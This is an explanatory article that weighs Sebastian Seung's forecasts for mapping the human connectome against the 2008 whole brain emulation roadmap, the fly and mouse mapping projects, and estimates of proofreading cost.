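# Sebastian Seung's forecasts for mapping the human connectome and emulating a brain

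## Brain maps, brain emulation and the 2008 roadmap

A connectome is a complete map of the connections between neurons in a nervous system, down to single synapses, the junctions through which one neuron signals to another. Connectomics is the field that produces and studies these maps. Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical further step, a computer model detailed enough to behave as one particular brain would. Most proposals for an emulation start from something like a connectome, but so far no one has built a working emulation of any animal whose connectome is complete.

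Sebastian Seung, a Princeton University neuroscientist who wrote the 2012 book *Connectome*, has made public forecasts about mapping the human connectome and emulating a brain. He trained as a theoretical physicist and began working on automated neuron tracing in 2006 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Sebastian Seung's Quest to Map the Human Brain* (Cook, 2015) describes him and his students packing a computer workstation into their luggage for a trip to Heidelberg at the start of the work. By 2007, according to Seung Lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era*, his group was analyzing pictures of brain tissue with convolutional networks, a kind of image-recognition software that learns from examples. He moved to Princeton in 2014.

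### Making a connectome

The thinnest branches of neurons are about 50 nanometres across, and an ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 200 nanometres. Connectomics has therefore relied mostly on electron microscopes, which resolve far finer detail, but only in dead tissue and only one thin layer at a time. The procedure is much the same across species. *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* (Mulcahy, Witvliet and colleagues, 2018) describes it in full for *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long.

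Researchers first preserve the tissue, either by soaking it in chemical fixatives or, for something as small as a worm, by freezing it under high pressure so fast that damaging ice crystals cannot grow. They stain it with heavy metals such as osmium to make the cell membranes stand out. They then set it in resin and cut it into slices 50 nanometres thick or thinner, because fine branches are hard to follow between thicker slices. An electron microscope images each slice, at one or two nanometres per pixel for the worm. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes an alternative in which the microscope images the top of an uncut block, a blade removes that layer, and the cycle repeats. With either method, software must stitch and align the images into a single volume, correcting for tissue squashed by the knife and distortions from the lens.

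The result at this point is a very large, unlabelled three-dimensional picture. In segmentation, software traces each neuron through the stack, which a person used to do. A person or program must also find the synapses, which an expert recognises by their small vesicles and thickened membranes. This takes judgement. Mulcahy and colleagues have three people mark the synapses independently, because it is easy to miss small ones or ones that the knife cut at an awkward angle.

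The last step is proofreading, which corrects the errors left by segmentation. A merge error joins two neurons into one, and a split error breaks one neuron into pieces. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, calls proofreading by far the most labour-intensive step and says it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches.

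The images used to map the fruit fly connectome consist of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres. At that resolution, one cubic millimetre of tissue contains about 1.6 million billion voxels, or 1.6 petabytes at one byte each. A human brain has roughly a million times that volume.

The word "connectome" can also mean a much coarser map. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can show, at a scale of millimetres, the large bundles of fibres that run between regions of a living person's brain. The Human Connectome Project, which the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2009, produced such maps. They do not show individual neurons or synapses. Newspaper reports that scientists have "mapped the human connectome" nearly always refer to these maps, which have no bearing on whether Seung's forecasts are on course.

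### The worm

The first connectome, that of *C. elegans*, shows how much time tracing neurons can take. Sydney Brenner, a biologist in Cambridge, chose the worm in the 1960s partly because its nervous system, with 302 neurons in the usual hermaphrodite form, was small enough to describe completely. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) recounts how Brenner hired John White in 1969 to do the tracing by computer. The machine filled a room and had 64 kilobytes of memory, and the job was too big for it, so the technician Eileen Southgate did much of the tracing by hand. She printed the micrographs on large sheets and wrote a coloured number on each neuron's cross-section in every picture. When two trails of numbers met at a branch point, they belonged to the same cell, and she had to rub out one trail and renumber it, which would now be called correcting a split error.

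The finished diagram had about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts. Most writers round this to 7,000 connections. The paper came out in 1986. Emmons counts fifteen years of work from White's arrival, while Seung said twelve in a 2010 talk, according to notes by Zuckerman (2010) in *TEDGlobal*.

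Imaging accounted for little of that. *High-resolution synchrotron-based X-ray microtomography* puts imaging at about a thousand hours and segmentation at some twelve years of part-time work by one scientist. If part-time meant half-time, segmentation took around twelve times as long as imaging, and Seung's forecasts for the human brain would depend on segmentation time. The work has since become much faster. Jain and Lichtman note that a later project finished eight worm connectomes in two years, and the fly brain and pieces of mouse brain have followed.

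White and Southgate pieced the 1986 map together from several worms, because none of the series of slices covered a whole animal. They relied on the close similarity of one worm's wiring to another's. This matters for emulation because the resulting map describes the species, and nobody could have used it to reproduce the behaviour of a particular worm.

### What a map leaves out

Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years but have not produced a working copy of the worm. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome*, writes that the circuits behind its behaviour remain incompletely described and that the functions of many of its neurons are still unknown. The foundation Carboncopies (2025), which promotes brain emulation, concedes that there is no validated working model of any brain, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

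This is partly because electron microscopy records shape. Jain and Lichtman, two of the leading makers of connectomes (Jain is a former member of Seung's laboratory), say a purely anatomical reconstruction mostly misses which receptors a synapse uses, which ion channels set how readily a cell fires, and how neuromodulators act. Neuromodulators are signalling chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that change how a circuit behaves without changing its wiring. Jain and Lichtman think structure alone is not enough for a simulation.

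*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, is the most thorough early attempt to say what would be enough to emulate a brain. The roadmap grew out of a workshop they held in May 2007 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where they worked, with neuroscientists, microscopists and computing specialists. They call a model a simulation if it has only some of the original's relevant properties, and an emulation if it has all of them, one to one.

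A footnote formally defines the difference between simulation and emulation. The first system has a state x that changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its internal dynamics also match, meaning that F = f once the states of the two systems have been matched one to one.

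Brains probably fail this strict test, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, and a chaotic system drifts away from any copy that starts slightly differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already in the brain.

The 2008 roadmap also ranks what a project might achieve. The lowest levels are a parts list, a complete scan and a database combining the two, which it describes as milestones that do not amount to an emulation. Even a perfect connectome belongs with these milestones. The next level is a model that shows basic activity typical of the species, such as the rhythms of deep sleep, followed by one with the species' full range of behaviour and learning, and then an emulation of an individual, which would keep most of the memories and skills of the scanned brain.

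### The three stages and the levels of detail

The roadmap divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning means preserving, slicing and imaging a brain. Translation turns the images into a software model, first by tracing neurons and finding synapses, then by identifying cell types and estimating quantities such as the strength of each synapse. Simulation means running the model on a large enough computer, with a simulated body and surroundings. Connectomics supplies the scanning and roughly the first half of the translation.

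Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that emulating a brain requires a full inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not an understanding of how the whole brain produces thought. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from models of whole mental functions (level 1) down to quantum physics (level 11). In an informal poll on how much detail is needed, most people at the workshop settled on levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that elements of levels 8 or 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes, would be necessary at least at first.

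| Level | What the model tracks | Memory | Operations per second | Earliest year for a $1 million computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 8 petabytes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5, electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages along each cell | 10 petabytes | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6, metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1 exabyte | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |

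The figures for computing power come from multiplication. At level 5, the model divides the brain into 10¹⁵ compartments (short stretches of neuron), each needing about 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps per second, for a total of 10²² operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom then extended then-current price trends. The earlier date in each pair assumes that the processing a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years, the trend for supercomputers, and the later date assumes 6.4 years, the trend for ordinary computers. In every row, memory gets cheap enough no later than processing does. A project with a billion dollars to spend could subtract about 11 years from the earlier dates and 19 from the later ones. Their rough conclusion was that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades sooner.

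The level 4 row contains an error. Its inputs (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total, and correcting it would push the dates back by four to six years. Schons also gets about 10¹⁹ for a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons, and estimates that simulating it would take 20,000 graphics processors. A budget of a million dollars would leave only $50 for each processor. The optimistic date of 2019 was therefore wrong even for the least demanding of the three levels, while the cautious date of 2042 could still prove right.

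All these years refer to hardware for *running* an emulation, assuming somebody has already scanned the brain and worked out the model. The roadmap gives one comparable figure for the map. A full set of electron-microscope images of a human brain would fill about a zettabyte (a thousand exabytes), and a million dollars would buy that much storage in 2043. The images would be about 125,000 times larger than the level 4 model that might be built from them, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected projects to convert them into traced neurons rather than keep them all.

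### What the roadmap leaves open

Everything in the table depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A programmer can ignore the voltages inside a chip because the program's logic does not depend on their fine detail. A turbulent fluid has no such cut-off, and small eddies can alter large ones. If the brain has a cut-off at the synapse, a simplified rule can replace all the chemistry below it. If it has no cut-off, whole brain emulation is infeasible, as Sandberg and Bostrom accept. They expected the answer to come from trial and error, by emulating small pieces of nervous system at several levels and comparing the results with real tissue. Until somebody does that, the choice of levels 4 to 6 rests on the opinion of a small workshop. Level 6 needs a million times as much computing power as level 4 (with level 4's total corrected to 10¹⁹).

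They were also unsure how much electron microscopy can reveal about a neuron's function. Workshop participants thought voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres would be fine enough for levels 4 to 6, and the images behind the fly connectome are already finer than that. The main remaining worry is the chemical state of the cells, which hardly shows in such images. Sandberg and Bostrom used the worm as their example. Its wiring had been fully mapped, but detailed measurements of its cells' electrical behaviour were lacking, probably because the cells are so small.

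Six years later, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the single dates with probabilities. Each of his model's 100,000 runs randomly drew the level of detail required (centred on detailed electrophysiology), a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars, a future path for computer prices, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would need. Emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. In a fifth of the runs, computers never became good enough. If emulation arrives at all, the model puts the chance at only 2.4% before 2040, 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080.

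These percentages are less firm than they look. Using an older set of computer prices moved the median to 2059. Robin Hanson, an economist who had taken part in the 2007 workshop, objected on his blog Overcoming Bias that Sandberg had assumed the cost of computing would soon reach a permanent floor. But when Sandberg tried a steady exponential with no floor, the median moved to 2115, because the long-run trend is slower than the spurt after 2000. Sandberg described the inputs as guesses and advised treating the output with great skepticism. In 2026, Schons gave an earlier estimate of the late 2040s for a first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, provided that somebody first emulates an animal with under a million neurons. He allows that it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

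Scanning was the last technology to be ready in only 8% of Sandberg's runs, compared with 56% for hardware and 35% for neuroscience. On those numbers, mapping the human connectome faster would seldom bring emulation sooner. But Sandberg had assumed, by analogy with human genome sequencing, that scanning a human brain would take about ten years once serious work began, whereas Seung allowed the rest of the century for the map alone.

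## 2010 to 2015: Seung predicts human connectomes before 2100

In a 2010 TED talk, Seung had his audience chant "I am my connectome". This is the hypothesis that a person's memories and personality lie in the pattern of connections between neurons. He then told the audience that he did not know whether it was true, because nobody had ever had the technology to test it, according to the transcript on VoiceTube. A full test in humans would need maps of human brains, and in 2012 Seung began to say when such maps might be possible.

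### The forecasts

In *Connectome*, Seung (2012) wrote that he was convinced it would become possible to find human connectomes before the end of the twenty-first century. He expected researchers to move from worms to flies, then to mice and monkeys, and finally to people. The forecast is unconditional but fairly weak, because he predicted only that the work would be possible, not that anyone would have paid for it and finished it.

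On page 169 of the book, Seung made the bolder prediction that finding whole human connectomes would become "easy" well before the end of the century if connectomics kept improving exponentially. In the epilogue, he estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take a decade of intense effort if neuroscientists took it on as a "grand challenge".

He gave a more precise figure in *The Age of Connectome*, a Scientific American interview about the book. He said one could calculate the time needed for a human brain by extrapolating Moore's law, and that if computing is what limits progress, it would take "say, 40 years", or until about 2052.

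The last forecast of the period came from a conversation in the summer of 2014 and was published in January 2015. When Cook raised the question of whether Seung would live to see the first human connectome, Seung said it could be possible "if we assume that I exercise and eat right". He was 48 when the article came out and would be about 85 in 2052, so the joke is consistent with the 40-year forecast.

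Seung was much less ambitious at a public debate with a critic in April 2012, where he said he hoped to map a single cubic millimetre of mouse brain in his lifetime, Hutton reports in *Brain Brawl*. By the book's round numbers, that is a thousandth of the mouse brain he thought a decade of effort could finish. The two statements can be reconciled if he was assuming a large, well-funded project in the book and only his existing funding in the debate. Still, they suggest that his confidence in 2012 depended a good deal on the setting.

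### A million years per cubic millimetre

Seung's forecasts start from an estimate of human labour. By the 1990s researchers could trace neurons on a computer screen by drawing around each cross-section with a mouse. Extrapolating from their experience, Seung wrote that tracing one cubic millimetre of cortex by hand could take a million person-years, a figure his notes credit to a 2008 paper by Helmstaedter, Briggman and Denk. A human brain is about a million times larger, so tracing all of it would take about a trillion person-years.

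He was not consistent about the figure. In February 2012, the month the book came out, MIT News reported his estimate as 100,000 years per cubic millimetre. Two published tracing rates give an independent check:

- According to *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*, a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds at least 4 kilometres of axons and about 1 kilometre of dendrites (the output and input branches of neurons), and outlining them by hand takes 200 to 400 hours per millimetre. That comes to between one and two billion hours, or 500,000 to a million person-years of 2,000 hours each.
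- DeFelipe, in *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"*, cites a different team's rate of 15 minutes per cubic micrometre. There are a billion cubic micrometres in a cubic millimetre, so this gives about 125,000 person-years.

Both of Seung's numbers are therefore defensible. The difference between them also matters less than it seems, because a tenfold error shifts an exponential forecast by only three or four doublings, or about seven years if each doubling takes two years.

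Seung concluded that image analysis was the bottleneck, based on the labour estimate and on the worm project, where tracing took far longer than imaging. If computers took over the analysis, connectomics would improve as fast as computers did. The number of transistors on a chip of fixed cost had been doubling every two years, and the cost of reading DNA had fallen even faster. But he warned that growth in transistors per chip had begun to falter and that Moore's law could break down soon. New kinds of chip might keep it going or even speed it up, but he wrote that no one knew for sure.

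Imaging plays a small part in this argument, although, judging by the book's figures, it could be a bottleneck too. Collecting a zettabyte of images of a human brain in ten years would mean recording about 3 terabytes every second. Seung describes a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, that keeps a hundred events a second at just over a megabyte each. The brain project would need about 30,000 times that data rate. Laboratories can run many microscopes side by side, but cheaper chips don't by themselves make microscopes cheaper.

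### Software for the easy decisions, people for the hard ones

Faster computers help only if software can trace neurons, and in 2012 it could do only part of the tracing. Seung's laboratory used machine learning to train a program on neurons that people had traced by hand. The program adjusted its settings until its tracings matched theirs as closely as possible, then traced neurons in new images. It did well where the boundary between two neurons was clear, but made mistakes at the few places where it was not, for instance where the stain had not reached a membrane. People can usually infer a missing boundary from its surroundings. The program was worse at this, and one missed boundary is enough to merge two neurons.

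Seung expected the error rate to keep falling, but he also expected the images to keep growing, leaving many errors to fix. If a volume grows a thousandfold while the error rate falls tenfold, there are a hundred times as many errors. He therefore wrote that image analysis would not be fully automatic in the foreseeable future. He wanted software to make the easy decisions and leave the difficult ones to people, whose answers would serve as new training examples. He took the idea from Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted machines to amplify human intelligence rather than replace it.

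EyeWire, an online game that Seung's laboratory launched in 2012, was his early attempt at this division of labour. Its first target was a piece of mouse retina measuring 300 by 350 by 80 micrometres, less than a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. A player receives a small cube of images with part of a neuron already coloured in. The software extends the colour along a branch until it fails to detect the next part, and the player clicks where the colour should continue. Several players work on each cube independently and earn points for agreeing with the consensus. More experienced players then check the result.

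Cook reports that the game had attracted 165,000 players in 164 countries by January 2015. Seung wanted a company to turn it into something people would play purely for fun, to capture some of the effort that went into *Angry Birds*. By March 2025 about 350,000 players had traced some 6,000 neurons, or roughly 500 a year. At that rate, tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take more than 170 million years. The players' work was more promising as a way to train the software. Seung told MIT News that the software would need less help as people guided it, and in 2015 he still hoped that it would eventually do all the tracing.

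### Reconstructing the 40 years

Seung did not explain in the interview how he arrived at 40 years, so this calculation is a reconstruction. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about 1.05 million-fold (2²⁰) in 40 years. A human brain has a volume of roughly that many cubic millimetres. On this reading, analysing a human brain in 2052 would cost about as much as analysing a cubic millimetre of brain tissue did in 2012.

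Nobody could map a cubic millimetre in 2012, which weakens the argument. A millionfold improvement would cut a trillion person-years of work to a million, enough to occupy 100,000 people for a decade. Cutting it to 1,000 person-years, the size of a large but ordinary scientific project, would take a billionfold improvement, or 30 doublings. The improvement needed was probably between a millionfold and a billionfold, because the software of 2012 was already faster than tracing by hand.

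| Time per doubling | 20 doublings from 2012 (a million person-years left) | 30 doublings from 2012 (1,000 person-years left) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2032 | 2042 |
| 2 years | 2052 | 2072 |
| 3 years | 2072 | 2102 |

The 40-year figure is sensitive to its assumptions, since either a slower doubling time or a harder starting point adds 20 years. The forecast of human connectomes before 2100 is much safer and holds everywhere in the table except the bottom right corner. Seung's two-year doubling time was also cautious for its time, since the two price trends in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap correspond to doubling times of 1.1 and 1.9 years.

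A larger uncertainty is whether tracing improves with computing at all. To cut a trillion person-years of work to a million, software has to do all but a millionth of the work correctly, and to cut it to 1,000, all but a billionth. Running the same program on a faster computer doesn't make it more accurate, so Seung's condition, that computing is the limit, assumes that accuracy will rise with speed. That assumption was reasonable, because cheaper computing lets researchers train larger programs on more examples, but Moore's law does not guarantee it.

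### Simulation and uploading

Seung told Scientific American that everybody wants to simulate the brain once the map exists, but that he did not know whether this would be possible. He pointed out that having the genome had not enabled anyone to simulate a cell. He called simulation "a lot harder than people think" and thought that many of its enthusiasts cared more about science fiction than science. He allowed that a connectome might bring researchers closer to simulating a brain than a genome brings them to simulating a cell. He said that current theories of perception and memory are fairly simple, though they may be wrong.

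The last chapter of the book is about uploading, or moving a person's mind into a computer. Seung begins by asking how anyone would know it had worked. He answers by adapting the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed for artificial intelligence, in which examiners exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. In Seung's version, the examiners would be the person's friends and family, and the upload would pass if they could not distinguish it from the original.

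He also saw that the test could give the wrong answer. In sixteenth-century France, a man claiming to be the missing Martin Guerre moved in with Guerre's wife, had children with her, and had nearly won his court case when the real Guerre turned up. One could ask the upload whether it feels like the same person, but people with brain damage often deny that anything is wrong, and a faulty upload might do the same. Neither method can show that the upload feels anything. Seung believed that a sufficiently accurate simulation would be conscious and that the real difficulty was achieving that accuracy.

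An upload would need both a connectome and a model of how each type of neuron responds to its inputs. Seung assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike in all normal brains, so every upload could share one set of models and only the connectome would be specific to a person. An upload would also need rules for how connections change, or it could never form a new memory. He expected good versions of those rules to take many more years of research.

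Signals that travel outside synapses could also defeat the whole approach. Transmitter molecules sometimes drift out of a synapse and reach neurons that the synapse does not connect, and a connectome does not include these signals. If they turned out to be both important and complicated, a simulation might have to track every atom in the brain, which Seung considered out of the question "unless your remote descendants survive for galactic time scales".

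He applied the same standards to the best-known brain simulation of the time, Blue Brain, whose leader Henry Markram had promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain within ten years. Seung credited it with realistic model neurons but objected that Markram had no clear way to judge whether the simulation was succeeding. He also objected that Markram had to connect the neurons at random wherever their branches touched, because nobody had a connectome of the cortex.

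### Comparison with the 2008 roadmap

Seung's view matches the 2008 roadmap on most of this, including the need to know cell types as well as wiring. His example of drifting neurotransmitters shows how the scale separation that the roadmap relies on could fail at the synapse.

The roadmap counts an emulation as successful only if its internal workings match the brain's, whereas Seung's test measures only behaviour. A model with quite different workings could pass his test, as the false Guerre nearly did. Seung was also more cautious about hardware. He wrote that a computer powerful enough for an upload could conceivably exist by the end of the century, while all the roadmap's dates for levels 4 to 6 fall before 2090.

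The 40 years cover only the map, which in the roadmap's terms is finished about halfway through translation. The neuron models, the rules of change and the running of the simulation all come later. Seung gave no date for completing them, so 2052 is not his forecast for an emulated human brain.

### The objections

Some critics doubted that the map was worth making, including Anthony Movshon, director of the Center for Neural Science at New York University, who debated Seung in April 2012. Zimmer (2012), who moderated with the radio host Robert Krulwich, announced the question in *The Great Brain Debate* as "Does the brain's wiring make us who we are?" Movshon said he had nothing against gathering information but did not think the connectome was the way to do it. According to Hutton, Movshon argued that a connectome records the individual connections of one animal, while answering the big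 questions requires understanding patterns of wiring and activity that different brains share. He added that seeing the connections does not show what they compute, and that memory may depend partly on molecular switches inside neurons and synapses, which a wiring map would miss.

Movshon preferred that many small laboratories each study their own part of the brain. When Movshon seemed to compare connectomics with Blue Brain, Seung replied that he just wanted to map some connections. NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), a neuroscience blogger's account of the same evening, also describes Seung as pulling back from the larger claims in his talk and his book.

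Reviewing the book in *Nature*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote that researchers had had the worm's connectome for 25 years but were still far from reading its mind, because they did not understand how its nerve cells work. Seung raised the same problem at the debate and blamed the difficulty of recording from the worm's neurons. Zimmer answered that this difficulty should not matter if wiring really determined what a brain does. NeuroDojo reports the exchange but describes the moderators as too dismissive, since the map has done a lot to guide research on the worm.

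Zimmer's answer is a stronger objection to the slogan "I am my connectome" than to the fuller position in the book, because the worm may be a bad test case. Its 302 neurons fall into about a hundred types, so nearly every left-right pair of neurons needs its own model. Seung thought those models might contain more information than the wiring does. A human brain has billions of neurons but far fewer types, so the wiring should account for much more of how it works.

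NeuroDojo offers a better one, the eye of the horseshoe crab. Its light-sensing cells are all of one type and practically interchangeable, and researchers who knew how they were connected built a realistic model of the signals the eye sends to the brain. This is what one would expect from Seung's argument, but an eye with one type of light-sensing cell is about the easiest case anyone could choose, whereas the cortex may have hundreds of cell types.

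Daniel Levitin, a neuroscientist who reviewed the book for *The Wall Street Journal*, called it the best popular book on brain science he had read. But he thought a connectome left out the chemical state of the brain at a given moment and the rules by which experience changes its connections. Seung had conceded the second omission in his chapter on uploading.

Eve Marder of Brandeis University had experimental evidence for the first. She studies the circuits of about 30 neurons that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, and Cook reports that she found neuromodulators can fundamentally change how such a circuit works. Koch's objection might weaken as researchers learn to record from more of the worm's neurons, but Marder's applies to any brain in which the same wiring can do different things at different times. If the function of 30 lobster neurons can change this way, a map of a human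 brain is unlikely to be enough to predict what that brain will do.

Marder called the connectome "absolutely necessary and completely insufficient" for understanding the brain. Seung agreed but did not see this as a reason to stop mapping it. He told Cook, "Necessary is still a pretty strong word, right?" That is a good defence of making the map, but by agreeing with Marder, Seung concedes that the map will not be enough for an emulation.

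## 2016 to 2026: what has been mapped, and new estimates for the mouse

By late 2026 researchers had moved one step along the path Seung laid out in 2012, from the worm to the fly, whose connectome they had completed twice. They had also imaged and partly traced small pieces of mouse and human brain, but nobody had mapped a whole mammalian brain.

### The fly

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the first connectome of an adult fly brain, from a female *Drosophila*. Seung co-led the work. The map has 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as the worm has. Another group had taken the images and released them in 2018. Seung's laboratory and its collaborators realigned and segmented them, then put the result on a website, FlyWire, where trained users could correct it. The proofreaders included fly researchers, volunteers from the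 EyeWire game, and paid staff at Princeton, Cambridge and a company in the Philippines.

Proofreading took about 33 person-years, or 28 minutes per neuron. An earlier map of part of the fly brain, the "hemibrain" of 2020, took 50 person-years and contained a quarter as many synapses. Labour per synapse therefore fell about sixfold in four years.

The map is less complete for synapses than for neurons. Software detected about 130 million synapses, but only 54.5 million of them link two proofread neurons. Most of the others have a receiving end on a tiny twig that nobody has joined to its neuron. Raising the share of attached receiving ends from 45% to 50% would mean checking more than 700,000 additional fragments, so Dorkenwald and colleagues expect further gains to come from better images and software. They still think the map contains nearly all connections of ten or more synapses. It leaves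 out electrical synapses because the images are too coarse to show them.

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* presented a second fly connectome in September 2026, following a preprint by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025). Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It shows a male's brain and nerve cord joined through an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports 166,700 neurons and 44 years of human labour, or 32 minutes per neuron, slightly more than for the female brain. The two projects used different images and covered different tissue, but the comparison gives no sign that the labour needed to proofread a fly neuron fell in those two years.

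Having two maps also lets researchers see how much individuals differ. Fewer than 5% of neurons in the male brain are unique to males or differ in form between the sexes. Dorkenwald and colleagues likewise found that strong connections in their map mostly agreed with those in the hemibrain, which came from a different fly. The main neurons of the mushroom body, a structure that flies need for learning smells, varied much more. If learning makes an animal's wiring distinctive, as Seung's slogan "I am my connectome" implies, the mushroom body is one place to look for the differences.

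### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for, say, the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain. Seung said at the 2012 debate that he hoped to map that much mouse brain in his lifetime. In 2016 the US government began a $100 million effort to do so, Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times*. The project, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), published its main results in April 2025.

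*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Baylor College of Medicine recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons while a mouse watched film clips. The Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle then cut the same piece of brain into about 28,000 slices. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched the machine in shifts around the clock, because losing several slices in a row would have made it impossible to trace neurons across the gap. Five automated electron microscopes took about six months to image the slices. Seung's group at Princeton did the final alignment and segmentation of the images.

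The result was 1.6 petabytes of data and 523 million synapses, by Zimmer's figures (Bae and colleagues give 2 petabytes for the raw images). The software traced dendrites (the input branches) well, and 99% of the inputs it assigned to a neuron were correct. It did much worse with axons, the output branches, which are thinner and run farther. By September 2024 proofreaders had cleaned up the axons of only 1,433 neurons, out of about 84,000 that the team had separated from their neighbours. For most of the sample, the map therefore shows which neuron receives a signal far more reliably than which one sent it. Seung's hope of 2012 has come true for the imaging and segmentation, but not yet for the connectome.

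MICrONS also gives a simple way to estimate larger projects, by multiplying its figures by volume:

| | MICrONS | Whole mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 1 mm³ | 500 mm³ | About 1 million mm³ |
| Images | 1.6 petabytes | 0.8 exabytes | 1.6 zettabytes |
| Microscope time at the same speed | 2.5 years | 1,250 years | 2.5 million years |
| Cost at the same price | $100 million | $50 billion | $100 trillion |

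The data row is the most dependable because tracing requires similar resolution in mice and humans. In 2024, Google and its partners published data on a cubic millimetre of human cortex that took up 1.4 petabytes. The figures in the cost row are too high because the $100 million also paid for recording the neurons' activity and inventing many of the methods.

### Estimates for a whole mouse brain

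In 2012 Seung thought a mouse connectome would take a decade. He returned to the subject in 2020 in *The Mind of a Mouse*, a commentary in *Cell* written with Abbott, Bock and 22 others. They estimated that the images would take up about a million terabytes, or one exabyte, and that the project would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They wrote that imaging would have to run in parallel on a large scale for the work to take years instead of decades. They considered a mouse connectome, but not a human one, technically feasible "in the near future" and gave no year for either.

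Three years later, the medical research charity Wellcome estimated a much higher cost. Schons summarises its estimate as $200 to $300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, plus $7 to $21 billion for proofreading. The project could take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* recommends the mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years (2033 to 2038). It says proofreading might take 100,000 person-years with the technology available in 2023.

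The 2020 and 2023 estimates of imaging costs are compatible, so the disagreement is almost entirely about proofreading. The 2020 commentary lists staining, slicing, imaging speed and computation among the obstacles but does not mention correcting errors by hand. Wellcome's imaging estimate also depends on faster imaging. Its 20 microscopes would run for a combined 100 years, a twelfth of the microscope time a mouse brain would need at the speed of MICrONS.

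Estimates of the data needed to map a mouse brain vary less than they seem to. Wellcome's figure was 500 petabytes, half the commentary's one exabyte. Marini (2024), in *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*, an article on Google's site, gives only 20,000 to 30,000 terabytes for a mouse brain, which is 2 to 3% of an exabyte. The same article says that the hippocampus, which Google's team was about to map, makes up 2 to 3% of the mouse brain, so the figure is probably for the hippocampus alone.

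### Why proofreading costs so much

A segmentation program can be right almost everywhere and still leave a neuron unusable. The longest excitatory axon proofreaders have followed in the MICrONS sample is 18.9 millimetres long, winding through a block about a millimetre across. One missed link cuts off everything beyond it. The program can also wrongly merge separate neurons into one object. The first segmentation contained 7,050 such objects, made up of 17,753 neurons, and nobody could analyse those neurons until they were separated.

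Bae and colleagues report that an axon needed between 100 and 1,000 edits and that a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon extensions a week, so an axon takes between a day and two weeks. Finishing all 84,000 neurons would take roughly 340 to 3,400 person-years. Those neurons come from only about two-thirds of the sample, so a full cubic millimetre would need something like 500 to 5,000 person-years.

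Wellcome estimates 100,000 person-years of proofreading for 500 cubic millimetres, or 200 per cubic millimetre, which may be too low for the methods of 2023. Schons puts the cost of proofreading one rodent neuron at about $1,000, which also suggests that Wellcome's estimate is too low, because 70 million neurons would then cost $70 billion. Wellcome may have assumed less thorough proofreading, or that most neurons outside the cortex are easier to proofread.

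Small animals are far cheaper to map. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* puts the cost per reconstructed neuron at $16,500 for the first worm and roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to be about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

### How far automation has cut the labour

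Google's PATHFINDER, which came out in 2025, is the most important advance in software. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had checked, so it learned how real neurons branch and curve. The network scores whether joining two fragments would produce something that looks like a neuron, and the system rejects implausible joins. Schons says this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

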